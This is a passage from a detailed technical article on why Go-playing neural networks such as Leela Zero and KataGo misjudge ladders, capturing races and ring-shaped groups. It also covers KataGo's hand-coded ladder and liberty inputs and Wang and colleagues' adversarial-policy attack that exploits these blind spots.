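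Randomness in move choice helps less than these figures suggest. According to Tian and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero's self-play chose moves at random, in proportion to their simulations, only for the first 30 moves of a game. After that, it always played the move with the most simulations. A 40-move ladder can't fit into those 30 moves, so it reaches its end only if most of its steps get the most simulations.

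The way developers test new networks can also distort what a program learns about ladders. According to the 2-dan poster in MikeKyle's thread, the early Leela Zero project stopped a test match if the first results strongly favoured one side. Games decided by an early ladder finish quickly, so they counted too much, and for a time Leela Zero's handling of ladders swung back and forth. The post offers no data, but Tian and colleagues warn of the same bias. If developers start 1,000 test games and count only the first 400 to finish, the result favours networks that do well in short games.

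Mutual blindness can't be complete, since AlphaGo Zero eventually learned about ladders and Leela Zero's network 258 got both of xela's positions right. The network does seem to learn from punished mistakes, but slowly. As a program improves, though, it stops producing some of the examples it would need. xela noticed that networks which gave a low prior to running out of a working ladder often gave the highest prior to continuing once the stone had run. xela guesses that strong players seldom start bad ladders, so in their games it is usually right to keep running with a stone that has already run once. The network would then train on few positions in which a player has wrongly started to run and should stop before making the mistake worse.

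## What do KataGo's hand-coded ladder features do, and what do they leave unsolved?

A network learns ladders slowly from self-play, but ordinary code can read most of them exactly. KataGo runs such code on every position and gives the network the results. David Wu, KataGo's developer, reports that this got rid of its mistakes in common ladders but made it somewhat worse at rare ones.

### Ladder readers before KataGo

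Programmers were writing ladder readers before Go programs used neural networks. The University of Alberta's *GoLadder.h File Reference* documents one from the program Fuego, which also finds snapbacks (a group captures a stone and the opponent immediately captures the group). GNU Go's more general reader checks whether one side can capture a group, and it treats any group with five liberties as alive. GNU's *Reading Basics* says users can trust the reader when it finds a capture, but a "defended" result means only that it found no way to capture the group within its limits. The group may still have no chance of living.

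The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 also had a ladder reader. A poster in MikeKyle's thread quotes the AlphaGo paper as saying that the network's inputs included features taken directly from the rules, such as liberties and captures, and "one simple tactical feature", the outcome of a ladder search. Wu cites three other papers, from 2015 to 2017, on Go networks with features similar to KataGo's. AlphaGo Zero, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero did not use such inputs.

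### What Wu tried first

Before using the input feature, Wu tried several other ways of getting a network to understand ladders. He ran these experiments between December 2017 and February 2018 and published them under the screen name lightvector, in a project called GoNN. The networks learned from human games rather than self-play.

The first network was trained only to mark every group that the opponent could catch in a ladder. It learned this easily. Three or four residual blocks were enough for ladders of about ten points, close to the farthest that information could travel through so few layers. Near that limit, the network gave some working ladders a probability of only 70% instead of 95% or more, especially if the deciding stone was at the edge of the six-point-wide path.

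The same kind of convolutional layers learned ladders quickly when every training example contained the right answer for every group, which suggests that the convolutional design is not the only problem. In self-play, the network has to learn from the chosen moves and the winner that a ladder mattered at all.

Wu then built the diagonal scan into the network. A block shifted each row of the board one point further sideways than the row before, so that diagonals became columns. It took a running average along each column, giving the most weight to the first stones it reached. This let information cross the board in one step. A network with this block, trained to mark ladders, was fairly accurate at distances well beyond its normal reach.

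But when Wu put the block into a network that predicted the next move, the network still didn't learn ladders. He suspected that in human games, whether a ladder works is too closely tied to whether anyone starts it, so a network can predict moves well without working out which ladders work. He thought the result might be different with self-play. His result weakens the suggestion from MikeKyle's thread that the scan is the main thing a network lacks, since this network had the scan and didn't use it for ladders.

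Next he trained a network to both predict the move and mark the ladders. With four or five blocks, it learned to recognise captures at the edge, snapbacks and other short tactics, but it still recognised long ladders poorly unless he weighted the ladder task so heavily that move prediction got worse.

Simply adding the ladder results to the input worked best. The network then handled ladders mostly well, but it still sometimes failed to capture stones in a working ladder or kept trying to escape from one. Wu presumed this was because professionals seldom get into such situations, which left the network few examples of how to act on the ladder results.

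### The four ladder grids

The version of KataGo in Wu's paper takes 18 grids of zeros and ones as input, plus ten numbers that describe the whole game, such as komi, the bonus points White receives. Four of the grids concern ladders.

| Grids | Points marked with a 1 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Stones that the other side can catch in a ladder now |
| 2 | The same for the position one turn ago and the position two turns ago |
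| 1 | Moves that catch an opposing group in a ladder |

GoNN has the same four grids, computed in *model.py*. The code goes through every group of either colour and skips those with three or more liberties. If a group has one liberty, the code checks whether the group can escape when its owner moves first. If it has two, the code tries an attacking move at each liberty and checks whether either one starts a working ladder.

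The reading itself happens in *board.py*, on a copy of the board:

1. On the fleeing side's turn, a group with two or more liberties has escaped. If it has one, the reader tries extending to that liberty and also tries capturing any adjacent attacking stones that are in atari.
2. On the attacker's turn, a group with one liberty is lost and a group with three or more has escaped. If it has two, the reader tries filling them.
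3. When a line of play ends, the reader takes back moves and tries the alternatives. It counts the group as caught only if the attacker has an answer to everything the fleeing side can try.

This is a small minimax search that never estimates anything, because every line ends in a capture or an escape.

The ladder search stays fast by skipping attacking moves that would let the group escape. In xela's ladder, after White's G4 and Black's F5, the black group has liberties at F6 and G5. If White played G5, Black could extend to F6, which has three empty neighbours, and have three liberties. The search detects this without playing out the moves, so it tries only F6 for White. In a plain ladder, this leaves one sensible attacking move and one reply at each step, so the search can follow a 60-move chase with little branching. The code allows for up to 722 moves on a 19×19 board.

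### What the network receives in one position

I applied these rules by hand to xela's two positions, with White to move, and got the following marks in the lower left corner. I assumed that the last two moves didn't affect any of these marks.

| Grid | Ladder works | Ladder fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can be caught now | F4, D3 | D3 |
| Could be caught one turn ago | F4, D3 | D3 |
| Could be caught two turns ago | F4, D3 | D3 |
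| Moves that catch an opposing group | G4 | none |

F4 is the black stone at the start of the ladder. D3 is a white stone in atari. If White extends to C3, Black can chase the group along the bottom edge and capture it. This second, much shorter ladder exists in both positions, so its mark stays the same.

The positions otherwise differ only in distant stones, which most of the Leela Zero networks failed to take into account. KataGo's input also differs at G4 itself, so a single layer of its network can distinguish the two cases without carrying information across the board or finding the first stone on a diagonal.

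The marks don't depend on whose turn it is. If it were Black's turn in the working ladder, F4 would still have a mark, although Black could save the stone by moving first. A mark on a group with one liberty means that its owner can't save it even by moving first. The network can distinguish the two cases because other input grids give the liberty counts.

Comparing the current grid with the earlier ones also shows whether the last move changed any marks. After Black plays the ladder breaker at P15 in Dave Sigaty's test, for example, F4 would be marked in the previous turn's grid but not in the current one.

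The grids also help make up for the shortage of finished ladders in self-play. The input includes a ladder's result from its first step, so the network can learn what a mark means from short ladders and apply that to long ones.

KataGo's self-play also adds some of the unusual positions that human games lacked. According to Wu's paper, KataGo branches off after 2.5% of positions to try a different move, occasionally a completely random one, and searches for the best reply. The paper doesn't mention ladders as a reason, but such a branch can start a bad ladder, and the search can then find how to punish it.

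### Which ladders the reader misses

Because the reader plays out the moves, it can handle counter-ataris, which a scan for the first stone would get wrong.

However, the attacker in this search may only play on the fleeing group's liberties and must give atari with every move. The search therefore misses nets, in which the attacker plays a looser move that blocks all the ways out, and any chase in which the group briefly gets a third liberty. As with GNU Go's reader, the presence of a mark is more informative than its absence, because an unmarked group may still be lost.

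The code also handles ko cautiously, a shape in which the players could take back a single stone from each other forever if the rules allowed immediate recapture. If the attack leaves a ko, the code normally treats the fleeing side as having escaped. According to a comment in the code, Wu didn't want ladders that depend on a ko to count as captures.

Two other gaps matter more in actual play. First, the reader only checks ladders that are one move from starting. A group with three liberties that would fall into a ladder after two more exchanges gets no mark until the search reaches that later position. Second, the reader never checks moves elsewhere on the board. In the working ladder, P15 has no mark before Black plays there, although that move would break the ladder. The network and the search have to find such moves themselves, along with any threats a player could make on the way.

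KataGo probably still uses these grids. Its release notes from version 1.15 (2024) to version 1.16.5 (*Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, 2026) list many changes to training and search, but not the removal of the ladder inputs. Those notes predate the transformer networks of August 2026. Wu would have more reason to drop the grids from them than from the convolutional networks, because transformers handle distant stones better, but I know of no sign that he has.

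### How much the features are worth

Wu measured the value of KataGo's components in training runs of about two days, each leaving out a different component. In one run, the network received only the stones, the recent moves and the rules of the game as inputs. After the same amount of self-play computation, it reached an Elo rating of 1,168, compared with 1,329 for the full version, which means the full version should win about 72% of games between them. The reduced version needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach a given strength.

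The ladder grids' share of this is unknown, because Wu removed several things together:

- the four ladder grids
- the three grids that mark stones with one, two or three liberties
- the grids that mark areas where a player is safe even without ever answering
- a number that depends on the board size and White's bonus
- two small adjustments to passing at the end of the game

The last of these only slightly sped up the end of games, so I suspect the ladder and liberty inputs account for most of the difference. Wu has also said that liberty inputs alone did little for ladders, because the groups at the start of a ladder are small and networks already count their liberties well. The two kinds of input therefore probably help in different positions.

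Even a separate run without the ladder grids would have measured playing strength, not ladder mistakes. The GoNN experiments show that an overall measure can barely change when ladder play improves a lot, because no ladder matters in most positions. Adding ladder results to the input there reduced the error in predicting moves by only a little more than the 0.003 to 0.008 that Wu got from the extra ladder task. His finished five-block networks had an error of about 1.4 to 1.6 on the same scale. Yet the network went from trying to escape working ladders to mostly handling ladders well.

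It's also unclear whether the 1.55 would hold in a longer run. Leela Zero's network 258 had no ladder inputs and eventually judged both of xela's ladders correctly, so the inputs may partly help KataGo learn sooner what it would have learned anyway. But Leela Zero needed many more games and a network twice as deep, and its ladder play was still unreliable afterwards. AlphaZero, DeepMind's later version of the same method, succeeded without such inputs, but in Wu's view it is "far from obsoleting them".

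### The cost of knowing that a ladder fails

In Wu's experience, a program with ladder inputs never seems to get common ladders wrong, and it evaluates other tactics well when they depend on a ladder. The inputs also save search effort, because a program without them may work out a ladder correctly in one variation and then have to work it out again in every other variation where it comes up. The ladder reader reads ladders in each new position before the network runs.

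The drawback appears in positions where a player should chase a group even though the ladder fails. Wu's examples are a well-known game of Lee Sedol's and a game involving the program Fine Art. The attacker keeps giving atari, the other side has to run, and the chase leaves a line of attacking stones across the board. If these stones help to kill a different group on the far side, the attacker can come out ahead without capturing the fleeing stones.

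Here the ladder input is correct but misleading. It shows that White cannot catch the group, and in nearly all the training games with such a position, White did better to play elsewhere. The network therefore learns to give the chase a low prior and a poor value, so PUCT gives it few simulations. This happens at every step of the chase, because the ladder reader runs again on each new position and again finds that the group escapes. The benefit to White appears only at the end of the chase. A program with no information about whether the ladder works is more likely to try the chase and so to find that benefit.

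Wu thinks ordinary ladders are easily a hundred times more common than positions of this kind, and he was happy with the trade-off. It seems right to me for playing strength. But the rare positions may matter more than their frequency suggests to someone using KataGo to study a game, since a brilliant chase across the board is the sort of sequence a player would want the program to confirm.

Wu could have supplied less information, for example by marking only the stones that the ladder would run into. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would keep most of the benefit. His experiment with diagonal scans suggests that it might not, at least for networks trained on human games.

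### The failing ladder of December 2021

KataGo has nearly solved the ladders that its ladder reader covers. A forum post by sunshower (2021), in *KataGo Ladder Blindness*, describes a position where KataGo was wrong.

sunshower had come across the position around June 2021, in a game between KataGo and Leela Zero. KataGo, playing Black, chose a move that relied on a ladder a few moves later. The ladder failed, and KataGo noticed too late. sunshower waited six months to see whether further training would fix the problem. In December the highest-rated 40-block network still recommended the same losing move after more than 500,000 simulations, over 300 times as many as AlphaGo Zero used per move in self-play.

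At the time of the mistake there was no ladder on the board to mark. The search had to play several moves before the ladder reader could detect it. Another forum member couldn't find the ladder in the post's image until sunshower explained that it came later.

That delay alone shouldn't defeat half a million simulations, since a search of that size normally looks much further ahead than a few moves. Wu replied that he saw "a deep ladder breaker tactic" that KataGo was reading incorrectly, and called it misreading more than a blind spot. If the escape depended on a move away from the fleeing group, the ladder reader could have marked the group as caught and been right about the plain chase, while the real result depended on a tactic that it never examines. I can't confirm this from his short answer, but it would explain why KataGo kept evaluating the ladder as working.

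sunshower also found that an older network had no trouble with the position. It was the last one from the training run before volunteers took over, and it too had 40 blocks. Both networks presumably received the same ladder inputs, so the difference came from what they had learned to do with them. sunshower asked whether continued training could introduce new blind spots. One position can't answer that, because two networks of similar strength will always disagree somewhere, and a person who goes looking for disagreements will find some that favour the older one.

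By the definition used so far, Wu is probably right not to call it a blind spot. Nobody has described a recognisable class of positions that share the fault, and it isn't clear that a much weaker player would see the answer. The position does show that KataGo can still lose a game by misjudging a ladder. Wu offered to see whether it would make a useful training example. Training on it would be a different kind of repair from adding another input.

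### A known fault and an algorithm for it

Wu could correct the misreading of ladders by hand because the problem was well known and a short piece of code could work out the right answer. KataGo's other hand-coded inputs are similar. Code can count liberties exactly, and an algorithm David Benson published in 1976 can prove that certain areas are safe no matter how many moves in a row the opponent plays there.

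The second condition fails for sunshower's position, even now that people know about it. A ladder reader is fast because each side has only one or two moves worth trying. If it also had to consider ladder breakers, it would need to try moves all over the board at every step and decide whether the opponent must answer each one. This is the same problem as playing ordinary Go, and the only good method for it is the search and network that made the mistake.

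KataGo also has a more general remedy that needs no code for particular tactics. According to KataGo's documentation, since late 2020 the search has compared the network's first estimate for a position with the result of searching further. It groups positions that share the last two moves and the same five-by-five pattern of stones around the last move. If the network's estimates for a group have been too high on average, the search lowers them by 35% of that average error.

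For a ladder, this means that if the search finds in one variation that White's G4 fails, it also rates G4 lower in other variations. Wu estimates the gain at 30 to 60 Elo over all positions. The correction is only partial, though, and it works only after the search has found the mistake at least once.

The first condition matters just as much. Ladders were an obvious candidate for special treatment because beginners learn them and programmers had been writing code to read them for years. KataGo already had ladder inputs when Wu first described it in 2019, but its weakness with large ring-shaped groups didn't become public until 2022, when people deliberately searched for ways to beat it.

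## Why do networks misjudge capturing races and ring-shaped groups?

Hand-written code could settle a simple capturing race by counting liberties, as a player does, and KataGo's inputs include some exact liberty counts. But the number of moves needed to capture a group can differ from its number of liberties on the board, and the network has to estimate it. For groups that form a large ring, that estimate can be so wrong that KataGo loses a won game.

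### Counting a simple race

In this invented position, the five black stones on row 4 are in a capturing race with the five white stones on row 3. Neither group can escape or make two eyes, and all other stones belong to larger, safe groups.

```
6  O  O  O  O  O  O  O
5  O  .  O  .  O  .  O
4  O  X  X  X  X  X  O
3  X  O  O  O  O  O  X
2  X  .  X  .  X  .  X
1  X  X  X  X  X  X  X
   A  B  C  D  E  F  G
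```

Black's racing group has liberties at B5, D5 and F5, and White's has liberties at B2, D2 and F2. Suppose Black moves first.

| Move | Black group's liberties | White group's liberties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 3 | 3 |
| Black B2 | 3 | 2 |
| White B5 | 2 | 2 |
| Black D2 | 2 | 1 |
| White D5 | 1 | 1 |
| Black F2 | safe | captured |

If White moves first, White captures first in the same way. But if Black has an extra stone on D2 before the race starts, the white group has only two liberties and loses even if White moves first. One liberty reverses the result, so a player who miscounts by one can mistake a lost race for a won one.

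Races in real games can involve far more liberties. *Counting liberties in Go capturing races* (Nakamura, 2009) analyses a whole-board problem that, after 27 moves, becomes a race of 22 liberties against 21. Black wins that race whoever plays next, but with one liberty fewer would need to play first. Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, which networks trained only on normal play fail to solve, also contains races between huge groups with no margin for error, according to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*.

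### Shared liberties and eyes

Two racing groups often have some liberties in common. A player who fills a shared liberty also loses one of their own, so both players normally leave these until last. Nakamura quotes a formula from earlier work by Müller that covers this case. Take an attacker who moves first and has no eye. The attacker can capture the defender if

$$\Delta \ge F, \qquad F = \begin{cases} S & \text{if } S = 0 \text{ or the defender has an eye} \\ S - 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

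Here *S* is the number of shared liberties, and *Δ* is the attacker's outside liberties minus the defender's. Liberties inside an eye count as outside liberties. The formula assumes one group on each side, no eyes or only small ones, and liberties that a player can fill without preparation.

In these examples Black is the attacker.

| Black's outside liberties | White's outside liberties | Shared | White has an eye | Δ | F | Result |
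| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | Black captures |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | no | 0 | 1 | neither captures |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | no | 1 | 1 | Black captures |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | yes | 1 | 2 | White captures |

The second row ends in a standoff called seki. Only the two shared liberties remain, and whoever plays on one puts their own group in atari, so neither player does and both groups live.

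In the last two rows, Black has six liberties in total, White has five, and Black moves first. The only difference is that in the last row, one of White's three outside liberties is inside an eye. Black can't play there until it is White's last liberty, so Black has to fill both shared liberties first and loses the race. The simple rule in Nordic Go Dojo's *Semeai 101* is that the group with the eye gets the benefit of all the shared liberties and the other group gets none. In its example, White seems to have four liberties against Black's seven, yet the race is very close.

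### Leela Zero's missed ataris

A network that receives only the stones has to learn to count liberties, and Leela Zero never learned to do this reliably. Its users found positions in which it failed to detect that a large group was in atari, or that a particular move would put the group in atari. Wu describes the difficult groups as large and often shaped like a sea urchin, with arms extending in many directions.

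Small groups cause much less trouble. Three connected stones have at most eight neighbouring points, all close together, so a few layers can check them. For a winding group of thirty stones, the network has to combine information from the whole length of the group to establish that every neighbouring point except one is filled. Any human player can do this by tracing the group's outline, though it takes a little time.

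The forum thread *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?* (2019) describes a related mistake. Leela Zero's network 203 was playing White in a two-stone handicap game against another program, PhoenixGo, and estimated its winning chances at up to 90%. It did not account for the danger of giving atari with a move that filled one of White's own liberties. Once Black answered the atari, White would need another move to prevent Black from exploiting the shortage of liberties. Leela Zero still did not detect the danger when the poster raised the search to 10,000 simulations.

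Bill Spight replied in *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?* that he had seen worse from an earlier program, Leela 11. He thought Leela Zero favored the atari because White would gain a lot if Black ignored it, and that only deep local reading would reveal the danger. He also blamed gaps in self-play, as he had for ladders.

### Fighting liberties

Wu takes the missed ataris as a sign that these networks learn many approximate rules rather than a general method of counting. The rules work almost all the time, but some combinations of circumstances are so rare that training never corrects the rules' errors there.

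He also doubts that a network would learn to count literal liberties. Strong players care about what he calls fighting liberties, the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group. For example, a group might have two liberties, one of them inside an eye. If playing on the outside liberty immediately would put the opponent's own stones in atari, the opponent must connect first. The capture then takes three moves (the connection, the outside liberty and the eye), so the group has three fighting liberties but only two literal ones.

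Nakamura gives a similar position, where a white group with three liberties takes four moves to capture. If Black starts by filling the liberties, White can capture five attacking stones and save the group, so Black has to play a protective move first. In another of Nakamura's positions, a black group has three liberties if Black plays first and none if White does.

A group's number of fighting liberties can even depend on which enemy group it is fighting. Wu gives the example of a group that has four against one enemy group and six against another, because two of the liberties, or of the preparatory moves they require, help in only one of the fights. A ko can make any whole number misleading. For a network trained to predict winners, an estimate that accounts for all this is more useful than an exact count, which may be why the network's approximate rules are so complicated.

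This helps explain errors in complicated races, but it doesn't explain a missed atari as well. When a group has one liberty and the opponent can fill it immediately, the capture takes one move by either count.

### What KataGo's liberty inputs supply

KataGo's three liberty grids mark the stones of groups with one, two and three literal liberties. In the race at the start of this section, both racing groups would be marked on the third grid. After Black plays B2, the white group's marks would move to the second grid. The network doesn't have to trace a group's outline to detect that it is in atari, because the first grid marks every stone in the group.

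Wu reported that once a network had liberty counts as inputs, its blind spots for liberty shortages went away entirely, as far as he could tell. He added that it could still miss clever local tactics or misjudge whether a group was alive. This was a developer's impression from using the program, and he gave no error rate.

The network must work out much that the grids don't show. A group with four or more liberties gets no mark, so the grids don't distinguish four liberties from fourteen. They also don't show which liberties are shared, which are inside an eye, or which need a preparatory move. At the start of the last two races in the table of examples, neither group would have a mark, although the races have opposite results. In Nakamura's position with the preparatory move, the white stones would have the mark for three liberties, although capturing them takes four moves.

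Search makes the inputs more useful because the code recounts liberties in every new position. As the players fill liberties in the search tree, the groups drop to three liberties and the code marks them in the input. In a race of five liberties against six, this happens after a few moves. In Nakamura's race of 22 against 21, it would take about 36 moves, and until then the search would depend on the network's own estimate of who was ahead.

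### Why a ring is different

Rings make it harder to judge eyes as well as liberties. An eye is false if some of the stones around it connect to the rest of the group only through the eye. The opponent can put those stones in atari, and the owner then has to fill the eye to save them. Players normally recognise a false eye by looking at the points immediately around it.

Landman (1996) points out in *Eyespace Values in Go* that this local test can fail when the group forms a loop that contains the eye. The stones on either side of the eye then connect around the loop, so the opponent can't cut them off. A ring group can therefore live with two eyes that both look false. Go players call this shape a two-headed dragon. Landman cites an example from a professional game in November 1988.

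To judge a ring-shaped group correctly, a player has to notice that it connects back to itself. Humans can see this at a glance, but a convolutional network has to detect it by passing information between neighbouring points.

### Wu's hypothesis about double counting

In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu says that large capturing races and kos can also be hard for programs, but that neither causes the misjudgment of ring-shaped groups. He suspects that the network learns something like walking along the group in every direction and adding up eyes or liberties until it reaches the end. A large ring has no end, so the network would count the same ones again.

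A simplified version shows how this could happen in a convolutional network. Number the stones of a group along its length, and credit each liberty to one stone, so that *ℓ(i)* is the number credited to stone *i*. In each layer, every stone takes the total from the stone before it and adds its own:

$$m_{k+1}(i) = \ell(i) + m_k(i-1)$$

All totals start at zero. Suppose a group of 12 stones has five liberties. If the stones form a line, the first stone has nothing before it, so the last stone's total reaches five and stays there. If they form a ring, the first stone's total is calculated from the last stone's.

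| Layers | Total at the last stone of a line | Total at any stone of a ring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 5 | 5 |
| 24 | 5 | 10 |
| 36 | 5 | 15 |

KataGo's 40-block networks have about 80 convolutional layers. If every layer passed the liberty count on, the count could go round a 20-stone ring four times. To avoid counting the same liberties more than once, the network would have to keep track of where each liberty came from, or which parts of the ring it had already counted. Wu thinks this would be harder to learn and use more of the network's capacity, and it would rarely help in ordinary games. He estimates that fewer than one game in a thousand has a large ring that isn't already safe for some other reason.

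The small ring of stones around a one-point eye causes no trouble, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such eyes are extremely common in the training games.

Wu's best evidence comes from editing positions. When he broke a ring but left the stones inside it surrounded and kept the other tactical features, the misjudgement went away. It also didn't seem to matter whether the ring's liberties were mainly on the outside or shared with the group inside. One reader objected that double counting couldn't fully explain the misjudgement, since KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports his view, because KataGo solves them when there is no large ring and fails when there is one.

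These tests are strong evidence that the ring itself causes the error. They are less informative about the mechanism, since any method that fails on loops would produce the same pattern. Wu is over 70% confident that the general picture is right.

### Why Wu would study eyes first

Wu has advised researchers who want to study a network's internals to start with eyes, although most discussion of the hypothesis concerns liberties. He found the same misjudgement with both and expects eyes to give clearer results.

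One reason is that a network only has to count eyes up to two. A group with two or more eyes is safe whatever surrounds it. This holds in almost all the training games, so a network that counts one eye twice should be nearly certain that the group is alive.

A group's liberty count doesn't clearly show whether the group is alive. A group with twenty liberties and no eyes is still dead if it can't escape and every group around it has two eyes. Training also gives the network few examples of impossibly high liberty counts, so different networks could respond to them differently. A researcher who found an inflated liberty count might be unable to predict how it would affect the value output.

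### What the comparison at layer 26 shows

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues looked inside KataGo for the error. They took positions with a ring group and broke the ring with tiny changes, such as changing the colour of one stone or moving a stone one point. The changes did not affect the best move, which player was ahead or the safety of any group. They built the original position of one pair by hand, took another from a human's game against KataGo, and adapted a third from a game in which the ring group was safe.

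They then compared the network's activations on the two versions of each position. At layer 26, roughly the 25th of the network's 40 blocks, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the entire board. No earlier layer had a comparable difference. The difference was fainter when the ring group was safe anyway. In a fourth pair, where the ring was already broken and the change had no effect on it, there was nothing unusual in those channels.

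The same channels also differed between the original network and a later one that had trained on ring positions. Since both breaking the ring and retraining the network changed these channels, they are more likely to be involved in the error.

However, the comparison doesn't show that any channel contains a liberty count, or that the network counts anything twice. By layer 26, information has had time to go round a large ring more than once, which fits Wu's hypothesis. But the channels could equally hold a later conclusion, such as that the group is safe, whatever mistake led to it. The retrained network had already begun to differ from the original at around layer 16, and differed more clearly at layers 21 and 22, so Wang and colleagues caution that the problem may start before layer 26.

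They also didn't replace the activations in these channels to see whether KataGo's judgement changed, as Du did with Leela Zero's ladder channel. That would test whether the channels cause the error. Varying the number of eyes on a ring, as Wu's advice suggests, could then show what the channels represent.

### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

The ring positions came from a larger experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to find KataGo's weaknesses. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. In a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

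The adversary's network was small, with six blocks, and started from random weights. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and trained only on positions where it was the one to move, so that it learned to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. Unlike KataGo's search, the adversary's search sampled the opponent's moves from KataGo's own policy network, so it could plan around moves that KataGo was likely to play, including bad ones. It used 600 simulations per move.

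A randomly initialised adversary would lose every game to a strong KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak KataGo network without search. When the adversary won often enough, they moved it on to a later network. Once it could beat the strongest network, they gradually increased KataGo's search to as much as 131,072 simulations per move.

The first adversary beat KataGo by getting it to pass too early. They played under computer rules that score the board as it stands, so stones that human players would agree to remove as dead still count. KataGo passed while such stones were in its territory, and the adversary then passed as well and won on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until it could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

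They trained a new adversary against this defended version. After about 220 million training steps, it consistently beat KataGo without search by exploiting a shortage of liberties. It surrounded a large KataGo group with kos and single stones in atari. KataGo often filled one of the group's last two liberties to keep two parts connected, and the adversary then captured the whole group.

This qualifies Wu's report that liberty inputs had removed such blind spots. The inputs give the liberty count on the current board, but a network without search still has to work out the count after its move. When a search tries the move, the code computes the new count. That probably helps explain why this attack almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 simulations.

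From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly attacked rings, and towards the end of training it also learned to beat KataGo when KataGo used search. The final version had played about a million games, less than 2% of the number used to train KataGo. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's, largely because KataGo's search used a lot of computation in the later games.

### Win rates at each level of search

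Wang and colleagues tested the final adversary both with the passing defence and without it, to check that the defence hadn't created the weakness.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Passing defence | Games | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No search | yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | no | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | no | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | no | 50 | 82% |
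| 10 million | no | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo plays better than any human with about 128 or more simulations per move, and that it is far stronger than the best professionals with 4,096. Ten million simulations can take over an hour per move on powerful consumer hardware.

The last two rows are less certain than the others because each is based on only 50 games. Their 95% confidence intervals run from about 69% to 91% and from about 58% to 84%, so these two results alone can't show that the tenfold increase in search helped. To finish in reasonable time, the ten-million test also ran 1,024 search threads in parallel, compared with 10 in the one-million test, and more threads tend to make a program weaker for a given number of simulations. Even so, the adversary clearly won more than half its games at both levels.

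The adversary beats KataGo but otherwise plays poorly. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS Go server, which ranked it around 17-kyu, a novice's level. Its wins against KataGo are therefore good evidence that it has found a specific weakness.

The results by board size are further evidence that the network's weakness is ring-shaped groups. The adversary had trained on boards from 7×7 to 19×19, but it formed rings and won only on boards of at least 12×12.

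The win rates may understate how often KataGo misjudges a ring. The team's Go expert examined ten games that the adversary lost and found that it had produced a ring or near-ring in all of them. In four, the adversary could have captured the group but failed to, sometimes because it played as if KataGo wouldn't defend. In the other six, KataGo broke out or captured some of the surrounding stones, but its moves looked much like the usual ones for tidying up a won game, so it may have saved those groups without detecting the danger.

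### KataGo notices too late

One game against KataGo with 1,600 simulations per move shows how the attack develops. KataGo, playing Black, reasonably estimated its winning chances at over 90% before move 10, since the adversary's opening was bad. At move 20 the adversary began to form a small square group in one quarter of the board. The group looked dead by normal standards, and KataGo's stones surrounded it. From move 74 the adversary used the group to help surround those stones, and over the next hundred moves KataGo's stones connected into a ring.

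Until White's move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. The expert thought that someone who had played for only a few months might have found the right move, but KataGo played elsewhere.

KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of such a game. The estimate then collapses, often only one move before the adversary captures the ring. In some games it swings back and forth first, for example during a ko fight. The adversary's estimates change much more gradually.

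A misjudgment of eyes could explain why KataGo's estimate so often collapses just before the ring is captured, even though the code would have marked the ring in the network's inputs as soon as it was down to three liberties. A group with two one-point eyes and no outside liberties has exactly two liberties and can never be captured. If KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as having two eyes, a mark for two liberties is consistent with that evaluation, but a mark for one liberty isn't, because a group in atari can't have two eyes. This explanation fits Wu's view that eyes are the better place to look for the cause, but nobody appears to have tested it directly.

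### Other programs, and a human without a computer

Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without retraining it. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that it won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 simulations per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF with 80,000. These rates are low, but a novice-level player would normally win none of these games. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's moves, not those of its actual opponent.

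The low rates don't mean those programs understand rings much better. Wu ran the networks of Leela Zero, ELF and another AlphaZero replication, MiniGo, on individual ring positions, and all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. He suggests the programs differ more in whether their usual style of play lets a ring form. For instance, a program that tries to maximise its score may ignore more of the opponent's moves while it is ahead, which gives the attacker extra turns to complete the trap.

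A person can adjust to these differences more easily than the trained adversary can. Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He first sets up a small group that the program will try to surround. When the program's stones form a ring around it, he surrounds the ring from outside and secures the capture before the program defends. He also has to keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

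In one game against KataGo with 100,000 simulations per move, Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 36 and the ring surrounded by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210. He also beat Leela Zero at the same level of search. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program then available on KGS. He also beat it after giving it a nine-stone handicap, with which a human professional would almost certainly beat any opponent.

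*Adversarial policies in Go* reports that ring attacks also work on Sai and Golaxy. Retraining has since made KataGo harder to beat this way, but Pelrine's wins show that an attacker doesn't need an exact sequence of moves or access to the program's network.

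## How can one or two meaningless stones change the program's move?

The ring attack steers KataGo into a kind of position that it already misjudges. Li-Cheng Lan, Huan Zhang and colleagues instead started from positions that the programs judged correctly, and looked for one or two pointless extra stones that would spoil the judgement. They describe the experiment in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*

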